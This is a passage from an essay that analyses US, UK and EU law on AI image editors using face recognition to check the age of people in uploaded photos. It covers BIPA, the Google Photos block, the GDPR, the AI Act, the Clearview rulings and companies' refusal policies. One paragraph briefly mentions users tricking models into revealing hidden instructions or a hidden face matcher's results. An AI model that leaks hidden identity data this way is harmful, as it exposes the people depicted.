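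None of these rulings establishes that a portrait app may scan a stranger's face. An American company with many Illinois customers would also find it harder to argue that the state's courts lack jurisdiction.

### Google Photos in Texas and Illinois

Google Photos gives some idea of how a large company responds to this risk. Its conversational editing feature lets users type or speak an instruction, and Google's Gemini model edits the picture. Google launched the feature on its Pixel 10 phones in August 2025 and extended it to other Android phones in the United States in September, but people in Texas and Illinois couldn't use it.

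The Houston Chronicle first reported the gap. According to Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025), Google confirmed it in October and said it was working out how to make the feature available to more users, but gave no reason, even when asked again. The other editing tools in Google Photos still worked in both states.

Reporters soon suggested face grouping as the explanation. Conversational editing required users to turn on this feature, which uses face recognition to gather pictures of the same person. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* cites the point that the photographer has usually agreed to Google's terms, while the many people in the pictures have not. The law professor Frank Fagan guessed instead that Google might be keeping pictures longer than Texas allows to train its AI.

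PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal* has an overstated headline, since the article cites no ruling against the tool. It also reports the Chronicle's finding that the same feature was available in other apps, in web browsers and on iPhones. This fits the face-grouping explanation fairly well, because Google would presumably have blocked the feature everywhere in the two states if AI editing itself had been the problem.

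Google extended conversational editing to several European countries, including France, in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Google Photos : vous allez bientôt pouvoir éditer vos photos* (2026). In November, Siddiqui and AssembleDebug found code for a version that could find pictures, enhance them and put them in an album after a single request (*Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*, 2026). It is unclear whether the block in Texas and Illinois was still in force by then.

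Google had good reason to be careful, because Texas sued it in October 2022 over face and voice data. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans’ biometric data* (2022) reports that the claim covered people whether or not they used Google. According to CBS News' *Texas accuses Google of collecting people's facial and voice data*, the complaint included "our children and grandparents" among the people whose faces Texas said Google had captured. Google called the case "another breathless lawsuit", and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.375 billion.

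That sum equals the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each of 55,000 violations, a small number for a service with millions of users in the state. But the settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it doesn't show what the face data alone cost Google. The settlement also didn't decide whether Texas was right about people who had never used Google's products.

In January 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app became popular for matching selfies with faces in paintings. Google disabled the feature in Illinois and Texas, even though the app asked users for consent and told them that it didn't store their selfies. Google left it on in Washington, where Proskauer, a law firm that follows biometric litigation, considered the law less demanding. Since Google avoided this easier case in Illinois and Texas, it seems unlikely to match strangers' faces there to find their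 birthdays.

Other companies may accept more risk, and Google's choices are only indirect evidence of what the law forbids. Blocking Texas and Illinois would also exclude about 44 million residents, roughly one in eight Americans. And because Google blocked users rather than depicted people, a similar block would not prevent matching a woman from Chicago whose picture someone uploads in Indiana.

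### The federal children's privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, might seem to protect children in uploaded pictures because its definition of personal information includes photographs of children. Since a 2025 amendment, the definition has also included face templates that can be used to recognize someone.

But the rule covers only information a service collects *from* a child under 13, and only if the service is aimed at children or knows it is dealing with one. When an adult uploads a picture of a ten-year-old, the information comes from the adult, so the rule generally doesn't apply. If a 12-year-old uploads a picture of a classmate, the rule can apply, but the company needs consent from the uploader's parents, not the classmate's. The rule doesn't cover 13- to 17-year-olds, for whom a date of birth would be most useful.

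### Whether child safety needs an exception

The argument for a new exception in Illinois is that a child can't sign a consent form before an uploader misuses their picture, and an abuser won't pass the form on to the child. Goldman titled a post on Martell "Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?" (child sexual abuse material). Child-safety advocates can also point out that police have used face search to identify children in abuse images, and that Texas already has an exemption for preventing illegal activity.

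Privacy advocates can reply that the legislature passed the Act because people can't replace a leaked face. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the face-search company Clearview AI under BIPA, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to offer its database to most private companies nationwide. The Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation was also a plaintiff, since survivors of abuse have particular reason to fear that someone could find them from a photograph. An exception could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect.

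In May 2016, Illinois state senator Terry Link proposed a much broader change to BIPA. He wanted to exclude data taken from photographs and limit the face scans the law covers to those made in person. The proposal was put on hold the next day, according to Monroy v. Shutterfly. It would have exempted image editors from most of BIPA, along with every company that wanted to search for faces for other reasons.

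A narrower exception could cover only age checks, but it would have to cover the gallery as well as the uploaded picture, so companies could collect teenagers' faces and birthdays without asking their parents. The benefit seems too small to justify this, because the tool would still lack the dates of most photographs.

The case for an exception is stronger for age estimation, because it needs no gallery. Companies probably don't need permission for it if other courts follow Zellmer. The legislature could remove most of the remaining doubt by specifying that an age estimate is not a biometric identifier as long as the company keeps no other data from the face.

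## Whether European law and company limits on face recognition allow the match

American courts have spent a decade considering whether a face template made from a photograph is biometric data. European law addresses the question more directly. Its rules depend on what a company uses the face for, so they treat an age estimate and an identity match differently.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data

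The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in the European Union. The United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both protect a recognizable person in a photograph even if that person has never used the service.

Under Article 4(14), as Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* sets out, personal data is biometric if it meets three conditions:

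1. It results from "specific technical processing".
2. It relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics.
3. It allows or confirms the unique identification of that person.

Under Recital 51, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, photographs are not automatically "special category" data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health records. Under Article 9, biometric data falls into that category when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely, and this processing is prohibited unless an exception applies.

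An editor that replaces the sky in a holiday snapshot needs a legal basis under Article 6, as it would for any personal data, but the faces in the picture don't trigger Article 9. If the editor computes a template to search a gallery, Article 9 applies to the new template and to every record in the gallery. According to EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), Austria's data protection authority held that Clearview AI carried out special category processing, which Article 9 covers, when it scanned a man's face and turned its features into vectors.

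The rule applies even if the template is deleted quickly, because the GDPR counts collecting, using and erasing data as processing and sets no minimum duration. The American appeals court in Zellmer left the equivalent question open.

### The exceptions in Article 9

Vlačihová explains in *60 miliard tváří* that Article 9(2) has ten exceptions. Most concern matters like medical care or employment, but an image editor might try to rely on three.

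The first is explicit consent, which has the same circular problem as in Illinois, because the company can't ask someone it hasn't identified. The Illinois workaround, a gallery made up only of volunteers, also looks weaker in Europe. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gave the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to greet consenting VIPs in its 2020 guidelines on video cameras. The Board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest it scans has agreed too. An image editor that compared every upload with a gallery of consenting actresses would have the same problem, because it would also scan people who hadn't agreed.

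The second exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". An actress who posts her portrait has published a photograph, but it is hard to argue that she has also published the face template computed from it. Many pictures online were also posted by someone other than the person shown. The Austrian authority noted that Clearview used photographs for a completely different purpose from the one for which they were published, and it found that no exception applied.

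The third is substantial public interest, which best fits a child-safety argument. A company can rely on it only if an EU or national law authorizes the processing, is proportionate to its aim and includes safeguards for the people affected.

The UK has such a law in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows special category processing that is necessary to protect a person under 18 from physical, mental or emotional harm, if the company can't reasonably be expected to get consent and the processing serves a substantial public interest. This is probably the best legal argument for a face search anywhere in Europe. It supports a search to protect a particular child at risk better than a search of every upload in case one shows a child. The argument also depends on whether the search is necessary to protect the child.

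### Age estimates under data protection law

Under the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) *Biometric data guidance*, information is biometric because of its qualities, but biometric data is special category only if a company uses it for unique identification. An age estimator might compute numbers that could in principle identify someone, but if the company uses them only to estimate age, they are not special category data under this test. Illinois law is less clear about such intermediate numbers.

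EU regulators also lean against the match. In a February 2025 statement, the European Data Protection Board said that age checks should not give companies additional ways to identify, locate, profile or track people. The statement was about users proving their own age, but a gallery search would also give the company an additional way to identify people, including people who aren't its users.

Article 11 of the GDPR also helps an editor that estimates age from appearance. If a company's purpose doesn't require it to know who someone is, it doesn't have to find out merely to comply with the GDPR. The company still needs a legal basis for estimating ages, most likely its legitimate interests, and it should explain the check in its privacy notice.

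### The AI Act's ban on scraped face databases

The EU's AI Act adds rules about the systems themselves. The most relevant ban is Article 5(1)(e), in force since February 2, 2025, which concerns how a company fills its gallery. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- a company sells, puts into service or uses an AI system
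- the system creates or expands a face recognition database
- it does so by untargeted scraping
- the images come from the internet or CCTV footage

Face recognition need not be the database's only purpose. It is enough that someone could use it for that.

The ban clearly covers a crawler that collects every face it can find to build a gallery of the general public. Whether it covers a gallery of 10,000 named public figures is less clear. The European Commission's guidelines define untargeted scraping as collecting as much as possible without focusing on a given person or group, so downloading portraits of listed actors seems targeted. However, Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the guidelines' examples of targeted searches come from police work, such as looking for one criminal or a group of victims. Article 9 of the GDPR covers the actors' gallery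 whether or not the ban does.

The ban probably doesn't cover a multimodal model that learned famous faces in training, because the guidelines describe a database as a collection organized for rapid search and retrieval, and model weights hardly fit that description.

A company could also pay to search a gallery that another firm scraped before 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap in the ban, which covers creating and expanding a database but doesn't seem to cover using an old one. The Forum was discussing police forces, but a company with an image editor could make the same argument. A gallery that nobody updates would gradually become less useful, especially for identifying children.

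Enforcement has been slow. Köver reports that Germany named a supervisor, the Federal Network Agency, only in the summer of 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, and it declined to say whether it was investigating. It could start by deciding whether the ban covers PimEyes.

Several other bans in Article 5 don't affect whether the match is allowed. The ban on live face recognition applies to police searching for people in public places in real time, so it doesn't cover an image editor checking an upload. The ban on biometric categorization covers systems that infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from a face, but not systems that infer age. The December 2026 ban on intimate images made without consent applies whether or not the tool knows the person's age.

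### Whether searching for an uploaded stranger is remote identification

A face search that avoids the bans may still be "high-risk", which means companies can sell it only if they meet a long list of duties. High-risk systems include those for remote biometric identification, which Article 3(41) defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

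Matching an uploaded stranger seems to fit the Act's definition of remote biometric identification. The woman on the train takes no part in the search, and the gallery is a reference database. The doubtful element is "typically at a distance", which a company could argue refers to a camera scanning a crowd. The Act's recitals do mention systems that observe several people at once, but the Act also recognizes identification after the fact, which police usually do with stored pictures. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, from epicenter.works, describes a case in which police compared a photo from a protest with more than 600,000 faces and then investigated an innocent person. The authority ruled the search unlawful. An image editor's search would be technically very similar.

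The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify remote identification outside law enforcement as high-risk. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft distinguishes remote identification by whether the person actively participates. The Commission also notes that high-risk status doesn't make a system lawful under other rules, so a company that complied fully with the AI Act would still have to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR.

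One of those duties would be very hard for an automatic editor to meet. Outside policing and border control, Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on a remote identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If an editor made 100,000 matches a day and each reviewer spent one minute on a match, the company would need more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. It would also be showing its staff the faces and records of strangers.

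A provider can exempt itself if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The draft lists searching and linking among preparatory tasks, but the exemption also requires that the output not materially influence the decision, and here the date of birth would largely determine it. A company also can't exempt the search by presenting it as a separate component. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Commission would assess components as one system if together they materially influence a decision.

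None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU postponed them for biometric systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A system lawfully on the market before the later date is exempt from the new duties until its provider significantly changes the design. This gives a company some reason to launch early, but the launch must comply with the GDPR to be lawful.

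The rules on age are much lighter. Biometric categorization is high-risk when it concerns the sensitive attributes in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, such as ethnic origin or health. Age isn't one of them, and according to SRD's summary, even classifying people by age for advertising isn't high-risk.

An age estimator may still require a company to notify people. Since August 2026, companies that use biometric categorization have had to inform the people exposed to it, and an image editor has no way to inform the woman on the train. The definition of biometric categorization excludes features that are ancillary to another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The recitals give photo filters as a possible example, but it is uncertain whether an age check qualifies.

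| Operation | GDPR, Article 9 | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating age only | Doesn't apply | Not high-risk under the draft; possible duty of notice |
| Comparing the upload with a live selfie from the depicted person | Applies, but she can consent | Not high-risk if it only confirms identity |
| Searching a gallery for a stranger | Applies to the stranger and to everyone in the gallery | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
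| Filling a gallery by untargeted AI scraping | Applies | Banned |

The second row includes checks like Face ID, which the draft leaves outside the high-risk class, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### Clearview AI as a test case

European regulators have already examined a face-recognition gallery of the general public. Clearview, a New York company, crawls the web for pictures of faces, computes a template for each and sells searches to police and security agencies. It claims to hold more than 60 billion images. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the result of a search as a report of similar faces and related data. To learn a person's age this way, an image editor would need a similar search system and the person's date of birth.

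| Authority | Decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamburg | 2021 | No fine, but the GDPR applies to Clearview |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million, deletion and a ban on further collection |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million and an enforcement notice, under appeal |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million, deletion and a ban |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| Austria | May 2023 | No fine; deletion of the complainant's data |
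| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million and four orders to end violations |

The three fines of €20 million match the GDPR's fixed maximum. For a large company, the limit is 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €80 million.

The regulators' reasoning would mostly apply to an image editor. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the lack of a legal basis, the breach of Article 9, and the failure to inform the people in the database or answer their requests. The Austrian authority added that even if Article 9 hadn't applied, the complainant's privacy clearly outweighed Clearview's commercial interests.

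An image editor could have a stronger case on that last point, because protecting children is a weightier interest than selling searches. But that balancing test comes from Article 6. Article 9 has no general exception for interests that outweigh a person's privacy, so a good motive doesn't make the template lawful.

Renting Clearview's gallery wouldn't solve the problem either. The chairman of the Dutch authority said Clearview's violations also make it illegal to use its services, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

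The EU decisions have had little effect on Clearview. The privacy organization noyb says the company never challenged them and ignores them, and Vlačihová reports that the Greek authority couldn't serve its decision. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where managers can be personally liable. The decisions have had little effect more because Clearview has no office in Europe than because its legal position is strong. A company such as Google, with offices, customers and revenue in the EU, couldn't ignore a fine so easily.

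The UK is the only European country where Clearview has contested regulators' action, and the dispute there has been about jurisdiction. A tribunal held in 2023 that the ICO had no power to act. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this and sent the case back for a decision on the merits. It held that "behavioural monitoring", one of the activities that bring a foreign company under the UK GDPR, includes automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025.

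The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026, and had not published a judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds of appeal: whether Clearview itself monitors people's behavior, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether work for foreign governments falls outside the law. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business.

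A Clearview victory would help an image company very little. The third ground is of no use to a business that serves consumers. The first two matter mainly to companies without a base in the UK, and a firm with a London office already falls under the UK GDPR for that office's activities. No British court has yet decided whether the gallery itself is lawful, so the best evidence is still the EU decisions, all of which went against Clearview.

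### Limits that companies set themselves

Some AI companies blocked their models from identifying people before any court required it. In September 2023, OpenAI enabled ChatGPT to analyze pictures using a model called GPT-4V. The model had learned to recognize some people during training, so OpenAI trained it to refuse requests to identify people. OpenAI tested the refusals on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. It reported in the system card that the model refused more than 98% of these requests and that the model's accuracy at naming people had fallen to 0%.

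OpenAI gave two main reasons for the limit when it announced the feature: ChatGPT isn't always accurate, and such systems should respect people's privacy. In the card, OpenAI leaves open whether a model should identify a public figure such as Alan Turing from a picture, and whether blind users should get special consideration, since sighted people recognize faces all the time. Some blind volunteers who tested an early version with the app Be My Eyes wanted to know who was in front of them.

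When Microsoft introduced registration for its face service in June 2022, it withdrew features covering age, gender, emotion, hair and makeup. Access ended immediately for new customers and a year later for existing ones. Microsoft kept the features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. For emotion, it cited the lack of scientific agreement on what a facial expression reveals. It also worried that customers could use predictions of any of these attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

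Microsoft's withdrawal of age prediction suggests that judging age by appearance is controversial too. The 24-year-old woman who looks 16 is arguably denied service unfairly each time a tool refuses her swimwear edit. But Microsoft was selling a general-purpose prediction that customers could use to set prices or screen job applicants. An editor creates much less of that risk if it uses an age estimate once, to apply a published rule about minors, and then discards it.

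Assistants have since diverged. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the strictest. In system prompts published in 2024, it told Claude to behave as if it were completely face-blind, though Claude could discuss a person whom the user had named. Its 2025 developer documentation still listed naming people in images as something Claude refuses to do. Google's models have been more willing to name famous people, as in Bouchaud's analysis of the Grok images. The companies are hard to rank firmly for late 2026 because they change these rules from one model to the next, and the same model can behave differently in a chatbot and through a developer's interface.

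### A model that must not name people and a safeguard that must

A company that followed OpenAI's 2023 policy and also identified people to look up their ages would need its system to recognize the same person for one purpose and decline to for another. This could fail in practice, because many new editors use a multimodal model to judge the upload and the instruction together. If that model was trained never to name a face, it may also refuse to give the safeguard a name, or report that it can't identify the person.

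The company could keep a second model, or a separate face matcher, whose output users never see. OpenAI did something similar when it used GPT-4 to label faces in its DALL·E 3 tests, but those pictures were generated, and OpenAI wasn't trying to find a stranger's date of birth.

A hidden matcher can still leak its results in two ways. Users may trick the system into revealing them, as they have often tricked models into revealing hidden instructions. The tool's decisions can also reveal a match, even if no name appears. If an editor allows a swimwear edit of a woman whom every other tool classifies as a teenager, the uploader learns that the editor probably found her record and that she is an adult.

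Supporters of the match can fairly reply that OpenAI's refusal stops a stalker from learning a woman's name, whereas the safeguard would use her identity to protect her. That difference in purpose matters less under data protection law than it does to the woman. Naming her to a stalker and checking her age both require the company to compute a template that identifies her, and a gallery built for one purpose works equally well for the other.

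### Necessity and less intrusive means

Child-safety advocates can correctly reply that European law was never meant to forbid reasonable protection. Privacy isn't an absolute right under the GDPR, whose recitals also call for specific protection of children. A legislature can authorize a face search if it is necessary and proportionate, and the UK may already have done so in part. Showing that the search meets this test is difficult. The search must help protect children, there must be no less intrusive measure that works about as well, and the benefit must justify the intrusion.

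The search fails at the first step for a childhood photograph without a capture date, because a birth date alone doesn't show how old the person was in it. It could help for the young-looking adult, but a live selfie and an "over 18" credential are less intrusive. If she doesn't know about the edit, a stranger's wish to see her in a bikini is little reason to search for her identity.

A minor who looks older is the hardest case for opponents of the match, because he can't be expected to come forward. Even then, an age threshold of 25 and a refusal to sexualize any real person are less intrusive than the match and would stop many of the harmful edits.

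A search might still catch a few children whom those measures miss. In the earlier illustrations, 50 of 1,000 uploads show minors, and a classifier with OpenAI's 2025 recall misses 1.5 of them. It passes about 739 people as adults, and the company would have to run a face search on all of them to find the missed children. If the gallery covers 5% of minors, the search finds 0.075 children, or one for roughly every 10,000 people searched. The inputs are partly invented, and a gallery that covered half of all minors would raise the yield to about one in 1,000. But that gallery would hold the faces of millions of children, so the intrusion would also be larger.

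The people whose faces are searched wouldn't know about it. In draft guidelines on police use of face recognition, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warned that systematic processing without people's knowledge is likely to create a sense of constant surveillance. If that concern applies to police looking for suspects, it applies at least as much to a company deciding whether to edit someone's clothes in a picture.

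A much narrower search would be easier to justify. Suppose classmates have repeatedly made fake nudes of a 15-year-old girl, and her parents want image editors to refuse every sexual or degrading edit of her face. They could consent to adding a template of her face to a list, and each child on the list would have a known need for protection. The tool would still have to scan everyone else's uploads to find her, so in the EU it would need a specific law that limits what else companies could do with the list. The tool wouldn't need her date of birth, because it would still refuse those edits when she is 25.
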